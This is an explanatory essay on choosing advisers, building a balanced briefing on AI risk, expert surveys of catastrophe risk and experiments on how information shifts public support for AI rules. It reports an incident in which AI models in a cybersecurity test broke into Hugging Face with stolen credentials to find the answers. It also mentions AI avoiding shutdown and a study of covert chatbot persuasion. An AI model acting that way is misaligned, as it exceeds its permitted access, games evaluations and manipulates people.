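Even if the neutral adviser says yes, she still thinks the chance that the rule is necessary is below 50%, so she opposes it whatever he says. She is then right 70% of the time, the same as if she had never asked him. If the sceptic says yes, however, she supports the rule. With his advice, she is right when the rule is necessary and he says yes (0.30 × 0.30 = 9% of the time) and when it is unnecessary and he says no (0.70 × 0.90 = 63%), for a total of 72%.

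This is because she needs evidence with a likelihood ratio above 0.70 / 0.30, or 2.33, to move from 30% to above 50%. The sceptic's yes is strong enough, with a ratio of 0.30 / 0.10 = 3, but the neutral adviser's is not, with a ratio of 0.65 / 0.35 = 1.86. Myers (1998) applied the same reasoning to foreign policy in *When biased advice is a good thing*, where an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can warn a leader of a danger that neutral advice would not reveal.

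The most useful adviser depends on the legislator's initial view, even when the advisers all have the same evidence, so the sceptic isn't the best choice for everyone. A third adviser, an enthusiast, might say yes unless the evidence is very weak, which would make his no more informative than his yes.

| Starting belief that the rule is necessary | Adviser who most improves her decision |
|---|---|
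| Below 25% | None |
| 25% to 42% | Sceptic |
| 42% to 58% | Neutral adviser |
| 58% to 75% | Enthusiast |
| Above 75% | None |

A legislator near the middle should therefore prefer neutral advice, while one who leans either way should ask someone who leans the same way. The best adviser also depends on how bad she thinks each mistake would be. If she thinks rejecting a necessary rule is twice as bad as passing an unnecessary one, she should back the rule whenever the chance that it is necessary is above one in three. A yes from the neutral adviser is then enough to change her vote, so he serves her better than the sceptic.

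A policymaker may gain little by picking an adviser who shares her leaning over a neutral one. *Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) builds on Calvert's work with a model in which advisers say whatever serves their own interests. Suppose a policymaker values a project at 2 plus an unknown amount that could be anything from −10 to +10, which only the advisers know. Her expected payoff is 2 without advice, 3.5 with a neutral adviser and 3.6 with one who shares her leaning. An adviser who leans against the project by more than 6 is no use to her, because he would object so often that she would ignore him.

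In the same model, a policymaker who also has to persuade parliament may want an adviser who is less favourable to the project. Suppose the member with the deciding vote leans against the project by 4.5. When an adviser who shares the policymaker's leaning recommends it, the member can infer only that the unknown amount is between −2 and 10. The average of that range is 4, which is less than 4.5, so she votes no. A neutral adviser recommends the project only if the unknown amount is above zero, which raises the average to 5, so she votes yes. A minister who wants an AI bill to pass might have a similar reason to seek a known sceptic's approval.

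Hearing more advisers doesn't always help either. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult a like-minded adviser, a better-informed but more biased expert, or both. As the expert's bias grows, the leader may do better to consult only the expert, who is then more likely to tell the truth.

### Do people choose advisers this way?

Nunnari and Montanari (2025), in *Audi Alteram Partem*, tested this kind of reasoning with 201 Americans and a politically neutral task. Participants guessed the colour of a ball drawn from a jar of ten, mostly blue. Before guessing, they could consult either a "blue expert", who sometimes said blue when the ball was red, or a "red expert", who sometimes said red when it was blue.

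When both experts made their typical mistake half the time, participants consulted the blue expert in 66% of decisions if six of the balls were blue and in 70% if eight were. Consulting the blue expert was the best strategy, even though it looks like selective exposure. With eight blue balls, a participant should guess blue even if the red expert says red, because the ball is red only a third of the time when he says so. Consulting him therefore leaves her right 80% of the time. The blue expert says red only when the ball is red, so following him makes her right 90% of the time.

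Participants made the opposite error when the red expert was more reliable (he made his mistake 30% of the time, and the blue expert 70%). With eight blue balls, asking the blue expert would still have led to more correct guesses, 86% instead of 80%, but participants chose the red expert in about 76% of decisions. They seem to have simply asked the more reliable expert, without considering whether his answer could change their guess.

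A preference for confirming sources is therefore weak evidence of bias on its own, because a careful reader could have the same preference. But the experiment doesn't show that political readers are careful, because its participants were guessing the colour of a ball. They knew exactly how often each expert was wrong and had no reason to want one colour over another.

### How a sensible choice can preserve a mistake

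Calvert's argument concerns a single decision, and a legislator who follows it repeatedly can fail to correct a mistaken belief. The economist Wing Suen showed in *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs* (2004) that people who prefer like-minded advisers mostly hear advice that reinforces their beliefs. This slows their learning, and if information takes money or effort to get, a mistaken belief can last forever.

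In the AI testing example, suppose the rule is necessary, so the legislator's starting belief of 30% is far too low. The sceptic will still say no 70% of the time, and each no is mild evidence against the rule. The first no lowers her belief to 25%. A yes from the sceptic would then raise it to exactly 50%, which is not enough to change her vote. No single answer from any of the three advisers can now change it, so if asking takes time, she has no reason to ask again. If asking had no downside and each answer rested on fresh evidence, she would eventually learn the truth from the sceptic, but it would take about a fifth longer than with the neutral adviser.

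Two legislators can also move apart on the same evidence. Suppose one thinks there is a 30% chance that the rule is necessary and asks the sceptic, while the other puts the chance at 70% and asks the enthusiast. The evidence is moderate or weak 60% of the time, whether or not the rule is necessary, and in those cases the sceptic says no and the enthusiast says yes. The first legislator then drops to 25% and the second rises to 75%, even though each chose the more useful adviser and interpreted the answer correctly.

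All these calculations assume that the legislator knows how strict her adviser is. Richard Suen (2025), in *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation*, found that when people are unsure how biased a source is and disagree about it, the same public information can drive their opinions further apart. Suppose the legislator mistakes an industry lobbyist for the sceptic in the example. The lobbyist would say no whatever the evidence, so his answers carry no information, but his first no still lowers her belief from 30% to 25% and his second lowers it to 21%. She is unlikely to discover her mistake by consulting him again, but an opponent of the lobbyist would have good reason to tell her.

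## What would a balanced account of AI risk contain?

A legislator who can't tell how biased her advisers are might ask her legislature's research service for a balanced file. Suppose she wants to know whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The researcher who compiles the file, like the organiser of a citizens' deliberation on AI, could aim for any of four kinds of balance:

- **Equal numbers:** as many arguments for the claim as against it, as in the set that the balanced group in Edinburgh read
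- **Equal space:** the same number of pages for each side
- **Strength of evidence:** more room for arguments with better evidence behind them
- **Share of expert opinion:** room for each view in proportion to the experts who hold it

All four rules can produce different files on AI risk. On climate change, the last two produce much the same file, because the evidence that humans are warming the planet is strong and nearly all climate scientists accept it.

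An equal number of arguments from each side can take up unequal space, because some arguments take longer to explain. Sceptics can say in a sentence that killing every human would be hard. People who are worried about AI often rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, because doing so helps with almost any goal. That takes pages to explain and defend. A researcher who includes one argument from each side will therefore give the worried side most of the file, and can equalise the space only by cutting that side's argument or padding the sceptics'.

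Selecting material by strength of evidence gives a different result again. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research written for governments, describes the evidence on harms from AI-generated media and weaknesses in cybersecurity as robust. It relies more on modelling, laboratory studies and theory for risks from future systems. A file selected strictly in this way would contain more about fraud than about extinction, although the legislator had asked about catastrophe.

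### Why an even count can move a reader

Including equal numbers of arguments for and against a claim is the easiest rule to check, but a file that follows it can still change a reader's mind a great deal. Suppose the legislator thinks a claim about AI risk is 20% likely to be true, and the file has four arguments for it and four against. She already knows the four against, and her 20% estimate takes them into account, so reading them again should not change it. The four in favour are new to her and independent of one another, and each has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Together, they should raise her estimate to about 56%.

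- starting odds: 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25
- odds after four new arguments: 0.25 × 1.5⁴ = 1.27
- new probability: 1.27 / 2.27 = 56%

A colleague who also starts at 20% may know the four arguments in favour and none of those against. If the opposing arguments are equally strong, he ends at 5% after reading the file. The two readers started with the same estimate and now differ by 51 points, though neither has made a mistake. A shift in readers' views is therefore poor evidence that a file is biased. If the Edinburgh participants knew the case against Scottish independence better than the case for it, their balanced set could have raised the Yes vote in this way.

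The count also depends on how an author divides the arguments. If all four arguments in favour rest on the same forecast of AI progress, they are closer to one argument, and the legislator should end at about 27% instead of 56%. An author who wants to help one side can split its best argument into four and still list the same number of arguments for each side.

### How far do experts disagree?

To weight each view by its support among experts, a writer must decide who the experts are. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares an audience at Harvard University with AI researchers surveyed in 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives results from a 2022 tournament for AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests. The newest figures come from the Forecasting Research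 Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which describes a survey from May and June 2026. All the estimates in the table are medians.

| Who answered | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 5% |
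| AI experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, before 2100 | 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Harvard audience, before the event | AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | 40–60% |

The questions differ, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, and the Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event about the danger. Summaries of a single survey can also differ. Among the researchers surveyed in 2023, the mean estimate was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because some gave very high answers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists public estimates by well-known figures, ranging from below 0.01% (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). A file that quoted only those two would give each side the same number of quotes and the same space, but most of the researchers surveyed in 2023 would share neither view.

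Experts differ less over smaller disasters. In 2026 the institute asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%, while the general public's figure was 35%. How much disagreement a file should report therefore depends on the exact claim.

Even on nearer dangers, two expert panels can give answers that are hard to reconcile. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over three rounds, letting them see one another's reasons and revise their ratings. The experts' mean estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities within five years was 21.5%, if organisations and governments took no extra precautions. A catastrophe meant, for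 example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts thought that if their smaller kind of disaster happened at all, there was a one-in-four chance of it happening by 2031. That implies a probability of about 0.62 × 0.25 = 16%, which is lower even though their definition is much easier to meet and covers disasters from any AI risk. The gap may be partly due to comparing a mean with a median, and partly due to Saeri and colleagues also counting intangible harms, such as the collapse of democratic norms.

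Forecasters' track records don't yet show whose opinions on AI risk deserve more room in a balanced account. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute checked 38 of the 2022 tournament's questions once the answers were known. AI had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Specialists were less surprised by AI progress, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Forecasters' accuracy had almost no correlation with how high they put the long-run risks.

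A single percentage can also hide how little anyone knows. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die on which one side certainly has a star and three others might. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 but could be as high as 4/6. A decision-maker learns more from both numbers than from one number between them. An account of AI risk could likewise separate what researchers have observed from what they can't rule out.

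### The case for letting both sides argue

The researcher could let people on each side make their own case instead of choosing the weights herself. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) shows when this works even if the reader isn't especially shrewd. In the paper's model, advocates can leave things out but can't lie, because the reader can check whatever they present. If an omission would lead the reader to the wrong decision, someone who would gain from the right one has a reason to supply the missing fact. The reader then makes the same decision she would have made with all the facts.

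A reader can learn enough from one advocate, such as a company, but only if she knows which tests it has run and what it wants. She can then treat any missing result as a bad one. This gives the company a reason to publish every result except the worst possible one, which she can infer from its absence.

In *Advocates* (1999), Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole gave another argument for competition, based on the effort it takes to find evidence. Suppose a minister asks one official to look for evidence both for and against a rule. She can't see how hard he works, so she can reward him only according to what she decides. Rewarding him when nothing changes would encourage him to do nothing, so she rewards him when his evidence leads her to adopt the rule or reject it. If he finds evidence on both sides, it cancels out, she does neither, and he gets no reward.

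If each search has a 50% chance of finding something, the official has a 50% chance of a reward when he searches one side. If he searches both, he is rewarded only when he finds evidence on exactly one side, and the chance of that is also 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50%, so the second search earns him nothing. Two advocates, each rewarded when the decision goes their way, both have a reason to search, because an advocate never wins without searching and has a 25% chance of finding evidence when the opponent finds none. Each may hide evidence that hurts their own side, but the opponent has a reason to look for it.

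This protection weakens when one side has more money. Suppose a company can afford five searches and a campaign group only one, so that the company finds something 97% of the time and the group 50%. The minister then sees only the company's evidence 48% of the time and only the group's less than 2% of the time, even though there was as much to find on each side. A minister who knew the company had more money could discount its evidence, but one who only counted arguments would nearly always side with the company or do nothing.

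Competition between advocates can fill in missing facts only if someone on the other side has them. Bengio and colleagues point out that AI developers keep much of what they know about their products and risk assessments private, so a critic may be unable to supply what a company leaves out. Readers can check a claim that a system broke into a computer during a test, but not a claim about what systems will do in 2060. Competition should therefore work best for questions about current systems, if outsiders can inspect them, and worst for long-range forecasts.

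### False balance

The main objection to presenting both sides is that it can make a settled question look open. Critics of the news media call this false balance, and their usual example is a report that gives equal time to a climate scientist and someone who denies climate change. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) tested whether exact figures on expert opinion would prevent the problem.

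In the experiment closest to policy, 402 Americans each saw one of four statements on economics and the percentages of a panel of leading economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. The economists largely agreed on two statements. For example, 93% agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2% disagreed. They were divided on the other two. For example, 38% agreed that a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, and 36% disagreed. A random half of the participants also read a short comment from an economist on each side.

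For the two statements on which economists strongly agreed, the comments made people think the economists agreed much less, even though the same screen showed the true percentages. These readers were also less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. The comments made little difference for the two statements that divided economists.

The order of the comments may also have mattered. When the economist who agreed with the statement came first, readers' average rating of whether there was enough agreement to guide policy was 3.25 out of 5, compared with 2.87 when the opponent came first. Koehler found that order had no such effect on how much agreement people perceived, so this could be a chance result among several tests. A cautious researcher could still vary the order between copies of a file.

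Koehler's experiment is good evidence that two-sided comments can hide an expert consensus. It doesn't show how far they would change a legislator's own position, because it measured what people thought experts believed, and most people had no strong views on these topics. Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* describes a later study in which a statement emphasising the expert consensus led people to give less weight to climate change deniers. Such statements can help, but Koehler's results suggest that numbers in a table may not be enough to convey a consensus.

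As the divided statements show, experts disagree about the risk of extinction from AI, so presenting both sides doesn't hide a consensus, and leaving one out would be more misleading. But this isn't true of every claim about AI. Criminals already use AI for fraud, and a file that pairs that finding with a denial would create the false balance Koehler describes. The researcher therefore has to decide for each claim whether experts disagree, and present two sides only if they do.

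Even then, two authors may be too few. Koehler suggests that seeing one comment from each side may lead people to think opinion is split into two equal camps. Some experts worry about extinction, others mainly about present harms or the concentration of power, and people who agree about the dangers can disagree about a bill. A file with one worried author and one unworried author would omit most of these combinations of views.

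### When each side studied the other's case

A balanced account of AI risk might bring people with opposite views closer together. Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tried something much more thorough than a written account. In April and May 2023, they brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew about AI, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

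Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. The participants debated online. Every two weeks, each also had a call with a member of the other group in which the two had to summarise each other's views. The sceptics also read material making the case for concern, and most attended question sessions with experts on AI risk.

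Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The gap shrank by about a fifth, almost entirely because six concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public had responded to recent AI progress, not to anything a sceptic had said. The project had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the gap would have shrunk without the debate. A sceptic would move from 0.10% to 0.12% if everything learned in 80 hours had a combined likelihood ratio of only 1.2, which is lower than the ratio for any one of the four new arguments in the legislator's file.

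In a survey at the end, each side summarised the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the groups stayed so far apart. Sceptics thought humanity would die out only if many separate things went wrong, and they distrusted theoretical arguments without real examples. Concerned participants thought that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive, and that competition would make developers careless.

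Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants what evidence by 2030 would change their minds. One of the best questions for narrowing the disagreement was whether independent testers would find an AI system that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even so, learning the answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents. Sceptics said they would respond to real demonstrations of such abilities, while concerned participants cared more about progress in making AI systems follow human intentions. A balanced account could include what would change each side's mind as well as the arguments for and against.

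The groups were also closer on some questions that bear on regulation. Both thought AI would probably surpass humans at nearly all economically important thinking tasks by 2100, with median estimates of 90% among sceptics and 88% among concerned participants. For a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, the medians were 30% for sceptics and 40% for concerned participants. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Two legislators could therefore disagree greatly about the probability of extinction and still support the same safety tests.

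These 22 people were chosen because they disagreed, and most had formed their views long before. The result is good evidence that committed people can remain far apart even after very thorough exposure to both sides. It is much weaker evidence about a legislator who has never considered the question and might change their mind more after reading four pages.

### How the International AI Safety Report handles disagreement

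The *International AI Safety Report* is the most ambitious attempt at a shared account of AI risk for policymakers. Governments set it up after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, chairs a writing team of more than 30 people. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers for the February 2026 edition. Civil society groups and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta reviewed drafts, but the writers decided which comments to accept. The contributors include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could cause human extinction, and Arvind Narayanan, who argues that AI is better understood as a normal technology.

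Bengio and colleagues mostly weight arguments by strength of evidence, and they don't count them or divide the pages between two sides. Their sections on individual risks list gaps in what researchers know. Where experts disagree, the report often describes the competing views. For example, it says that some economists expect new jobs to replace those lost to AI, while others think widespread automation could greatly reduce employment and wages. It uses four scenarios for the future of AI, ranging from stagnation to faster progress.

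Readers learn less about how the contributors disagree. In their introduction, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that contributors "differ on some points" but don't list the points or say how many people hold each view. Omitting these details makes it easier for a large group to publish one text, but it deprives readers of the kind of information that Saeri and colleagues collected by asking each expert for a rating.

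Weighting by evidence also has a drawback that Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly and evidence about its effects arrives slowly, so acting early may produce bad rules, while waiting may leave people exposed to harm. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), a United Nations scientific panel on AI similarly warned in July 2026 that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. A file that gives most room to the best-documented risks could neglect those for which delay would do the most harm. Bengio and colleagues respond by concentrating on risks from the most advanced systems, and they give much less attention to the benefits of AI. That focus is reasonable for a safety review, but it doesn't provide a balanced case for or against a bill, even if the account of each risk is fair.

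The evidence also dates quickly. The 2026 edition, which covers research published before December 2025, concluded that AI systems did not yet have the capabilities needed to escape human control with no clear way for people to regain it. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test used stolen or compromised credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to look for the answers. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* describes the UN panel's response in September. Bengio, who also co-chairs the panel, said that three conditions for loss of control had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it.

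People eventually stopped the attack, so it doesn't meet the February report's stricter definition of loss of control. The panel uses a looser one, under which control is lost when people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. A sceptic could accept every fact about the breach and still reject the panel's description of it. A researcher compiling a file in late 2026 would need to include the breach, give both definitions, and look elsewhere for evidence on what a particular bill would cost and whether it would have prevented the attack.

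## Does information about AI change what the public wants done about it?

A balanced account of AI risk can affect regulation only if reading it changes what people want governments to do. Researchers have mostly tested this on the public, usually by giving each person material that leaned one way.

In February 2023, researchers recruited American workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and surveyed them three times. In the first survey, the workers said how much they supported replacing human officials with algorithms in decisions such as where to send police patrols, who should receive food stamps and which defendants should get parole. Three days later, the researchers offered the same people a paid job reading eight expert comments and rating the tone of each. Some workers received seven positive comments about AI and one negative, and others received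 seven negative and one positive. A control group rated comments about fashion.

Four to seven days after the job, 1,502 of the workers answered the questions about algorithms again in a final survey. The invitation seemed to come from a different employer, which made them less likely to connect the survey with the comments.

The mostly positive comments raised support for algorithms by about 0.04 on a scale that combined eight policy questions. The scale probably runs from 0 to 1, because the standard errors are too small for its units to be standard deviations. If so, the increase was about 4% of the scale's range. The mostly negative comments lowered support by a smaller amount.

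Support for letting an algorithm decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building work was 12 percentage points higher than in the control group among people who had read mostly positive comments, and 8 points lower among those who had read mostly negative ones. Both groups had read the same number of comments, so the 20-point gap came from the balance of positive and negative comments. Opinions on using algorithms for parole and restraining orders hardly changed.

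This is good evidence that balance can matter when someone else picks the material. It doesn't show what an even mix would do, because nobody received four comments on each side. Some comments were also much more persuasive than others. Of the people who read mostly positive comments, 26% named one about AI's accuracy as the most convincing, while only 7% named one about how tiredness and emotion sway human judges. An even mix could therefore still favour the side with the more persuasive comments.

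### People who disagreed with what they read

The comments also swayed workers who initially disagreed with most of them. Workers who were sceptical of algorithms became more supportive after reading mostly positive comments, even though they could have seized on the one negative comment in their set, and those who favoured algorithms became less supportive after reading mostly negative ones.

In Edinburgh, by contrast, people rated arguments for their own side as much stronger than arguments against it. The two results are compatible, because a reader can find an argument weak and still move a little towards it. The subject may also have affected the results. Democrats and Republicans held similar views on algorithms in the first survey, and only 15% of the workers were familiar with ChatGPT, so few had a public position to defend.

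Reading about AI changed opinions more than working under it did. Some workers were told that an algorithm had assigned their job, and others that a member of staff had. The first group were less satisfied and put in less effort, but their views on algorithms in government were no different.

All these results concern whether governments should use AI, not whether they should regulate it. A worker who learns that algorithms are accurate might want one to allocate food stamps and still want a law requiring AI companies to test their most powerful systems. The experiment therefore provides only indirect evidence about support for an AI safety bill.

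### Energy use and rules for AI companies

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) measured support for regulation directly in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a positive text, a negative text or nothing. The positive text described how AI could cut energy use in buildings by about 8% by 2050, or by 40% if combined with other policies. According to the negative text, using AI in every Google search would take as much electricity as Ireland uses in a year.

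Participants then answered questions on scales from −100 to +100. The table shows how far each text moved the average answer, compared with the group that read nothing.

| Outcome | Positive text | Negative text |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will be good for the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies | −4.2 | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidising AI-enabled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |

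Each text's estimated effect on support for regulation is small and uncertain on its own, with two-tailed p-values of about 0.14 for the positive text and 0.05 for the negative one. Comparing the two texts gives much stronger evidence. Their readers ended up 9.7 points apart, with a standard error of about 2.3 points if the groups were equal in size. Chance is therefore a very unlikely explanation for the gap, and one-sided information about AI probably changes support for regulating it.

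Support for regulation changed only about a fifth as much as beliefs about the environment. People who had read nothing already favoured stricter rules, with an average of 42, and many may have had reasons unrelated to electricity. The positive text had a much larger effect on support for subsidies, probably because both the text and the subsidy concerned energy use in buildings. A briefing may likewise have the largest effect on support for the policy that most closely matches its subject.

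It made little difference whether the text cited a scientist or a news article. Readers of every version rated themselves slightly less informed about AI and the environment than people who had read nothing. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that participants may not have tried before to reconcile AI's energy use with the savings it could bring.

Participants read the text and answered the questions in one sitting, so the effects could have faded within days. No participant read both texts, which also address different subjects. One is about buildings and the other is about the electricity that AI itself consumes, so someone who read both could reasonably accept every figure and want both subsidies and stricter rules.

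### Campaign deception and a ban on AI

A text about one misuse of AI can also affect support for much broader restrictions. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2025) reports a June 2024 experiment in which some Americans read a short text about campaigns using AI to deceive voters, for example with faked videos. Of those who read it, 38% supported an immediate government halt to the development and use of powerful AI systems, compared with 29% of a control group that read nothing. With 497 people in each group, the 9-point gap has a standard error of about 3 points and a p-value of about 0.003.

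In a follow-up experiment with 4,451 people, the text accused either Democrats or Republicans of the deception. Support for a halt rose among Democrats whichever party the text accused. Neither party became less popular, even among independents, so readers seem to have blamed the technology more than the politicians using it.

Here too, participants answered right after reading, and no group read a case for AI alongside the examples of deception. Jungherr and colleagues point out that short texts may understate the effect of vivid stories that people encounter repeatedly.

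The results may also be out of date. In a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 78% of Americans said they had heard at least a moderate amount about AI. Many people may already know the main arguments, so the same experiment might find smaller effects today. Party loyalty may still predict people's views poorly, since majorities across the political spectrum said the government had done too little about AI.

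### A one-sided summary of balanced material

A legislator who receives a balanced file may read only the summary on top. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that shows why this could matter, although AI wrote the summaries and wasn't their subject. In the experiment, 2,004 Americans each saw a page of search results on raw milk, fluoride in water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had four results describing benefits, four describing harms and four neutral ones, in random order.

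Most participants also saw a 100-word summary that covered only the benefits or only the harms. Everything in it was already in the results, so any effect came from emphasis, not new facts. Both kinds of summary moved people's attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Summaries of harms also moved opinions on policy by 0.34 points on a six-point scale. Summaries of benefits moved them by only 0.06 points, too little to distinguish from zero. However, the difference between these two effects on policy opinions could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

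Balanced material on the same page therefore didn't cancel out the effect of a one-sided summary. But the participants may have hardly read that material. Half finished the whole study in under five minutes, and participants couldn't click on the results to learn more. Xu and colleagues questioned them straight afterwards, so it isn't clear how long the effect lasted. A legislative aide who worked through the whole file might be harder to sway, but a busy member who read only the first page could respond much as the participants did.

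### Citizens' deliberations on AI

Members of the public have received balanced material on AI mainly in deliberative polls, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), the organisers first survey a random sample of citizens. They then give the participants balanced briefing papers, have them discuss the issues in small groups and let them question experts who disagree with one another. A second survey measures how the participants' opinions have changed.

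In October 2023, Stanford University and Meta held a poll of this kind on AI chatbots. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part. Afterwards they viewed AI more favourably, especially if they had previously known little about it. The views of people who used AI and people who didn't also moved closer together.

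Meta used a community forum to find out what principles people thought its chatbots should follow, as its governance director explained in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024). Participants discussed questions such as whether chatbots should resemble humans and whether users should be able to have romantic relationships with them. The briefing papers gave arguments for and against each proposal, but someone still had to choose which proposals to include. Even with a balanced briefing, a discussion about chatbot design reveals little about whether people want a law on dangerous AI systems.

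Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, compared the participants with a randomly assigned control group that answered both surveys but received no briefing. They wanted to know whether deliberation changed the order of people's opinions, from the least to the most supportive of each proposal. An average can't show this. Suppose three people rate their support for a proposal at 2, 5 and 8 out of 10. After a discussion, their ratings might change in either of these ways:

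- **Everyone moves together:** 3, 6 and 9
- **People change places:** 7, 5 and 6

The average rises from 5 to 6 in both cases, but people change places only in the second. The study measured this with Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs of people who stay in the same order minus the number of pairs who swap, divided by the total number of pairs. In the first case, all three pairs keep their order, so tau is 3 / 3 = 1. In the second, one pair keeps its order and two swap, so tau is (1 − 2) / 3 = −0.33.

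Tau was lower among the people who deliberated than in the control group on 93% of the 44 questions. This is strong evidence that deliberation did more than push everyone in the same direction. Many of these changes may not show up in average support, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out.

The control group also showed that before-and-after comparisons can mislead. Its members' opinions generally grew more alike between the two surveys, even though they received no briefing and held no discussion. Among people who deliberated, disagreement grew on some questions and shrank on others. Without a control group, researchers could have credited deliberation with some agreement that would have appeared anyway. The eight-week debate between AI sceptics and concerned participants had no control group to rule out this error.

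People who started with extreme opinions moderated them slightly more if they deliberated than if they only answered the surveys. As in Edinburgh, reading both sides may have made people's views more moderate. But the deliberation combined a balanced briefing with group discussion and expert answers, and the control group received none of these, so the comparison can't show how much of any change came from the briefing.

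Discussion can also make the arguments people hear one-sided. Goyal and colleagues studied transcripts from a 2021 deliberation among American students on political, climate and economic reforms. Groups whose members spoke more in favour of a proposal later moved further towards it, and even members who hadn't spoken on the subject tended to move with their group. The link was stronger in groups that gave better reasons, but new arguments did not strengthen it. These are correlations, and people may have spoken in favour because they were already changing their minds. Still, a balanced briefing offers limited protection against one-sided information if nearly everyone in the group argues for the same side.

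### Balanced material about AI laws

A deliberative poll in October 2025 came closer to the decisions legislators face. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from the same Stanford lab, reports that 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals in Colorado's AI law. The law covers algorithms that help make decisions about people, not generative AI such as chatbots. The organisers compared the participants with control groups.

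This design suits the question well because the participants received balanced material on actual rules for AI, but it is better at detecting large changes than small ones. If the national control group also had 202 members, a simple comparison of final answers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 14 percentage points or more. Using each person's earlier answers would improve precision. As in the chatbot forum, no group received one-sided papers or chose its own, so the poll can't separate the effect of balance from the effect of taking part.

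*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, conducted in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Here too, participants read about both the benefits and the risks of AI, in this case in workplaces, policing and warfare. They then chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating it. They were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety ahead of innovation than if it did the reverse.

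The preference for safety was stronger among people who thought AI was risky and weaker among those with high incomes, a good education and professional or managerial jobs. People favoured safety overall after reading a balanced introduction, but because everyone read it, the experiment can't show whether or how it affected that preference.

### Slow persuasion and a single conversation

Every experiment so far has placed the material directly in front of people. In ordinary life, they may come across an argument only occasionally, while doing something else. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) compared these two situations in a 3,160-person experiment on an economic policy.

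For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that argued against each person's existing view whenever the policy came up naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. A third used an ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation in which the AI openly tried to change their minds.

The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a question with two possible answers. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. This is strong evidence that direct persuasion can have a large effect and that this kind of covert persuasion has a very small one.

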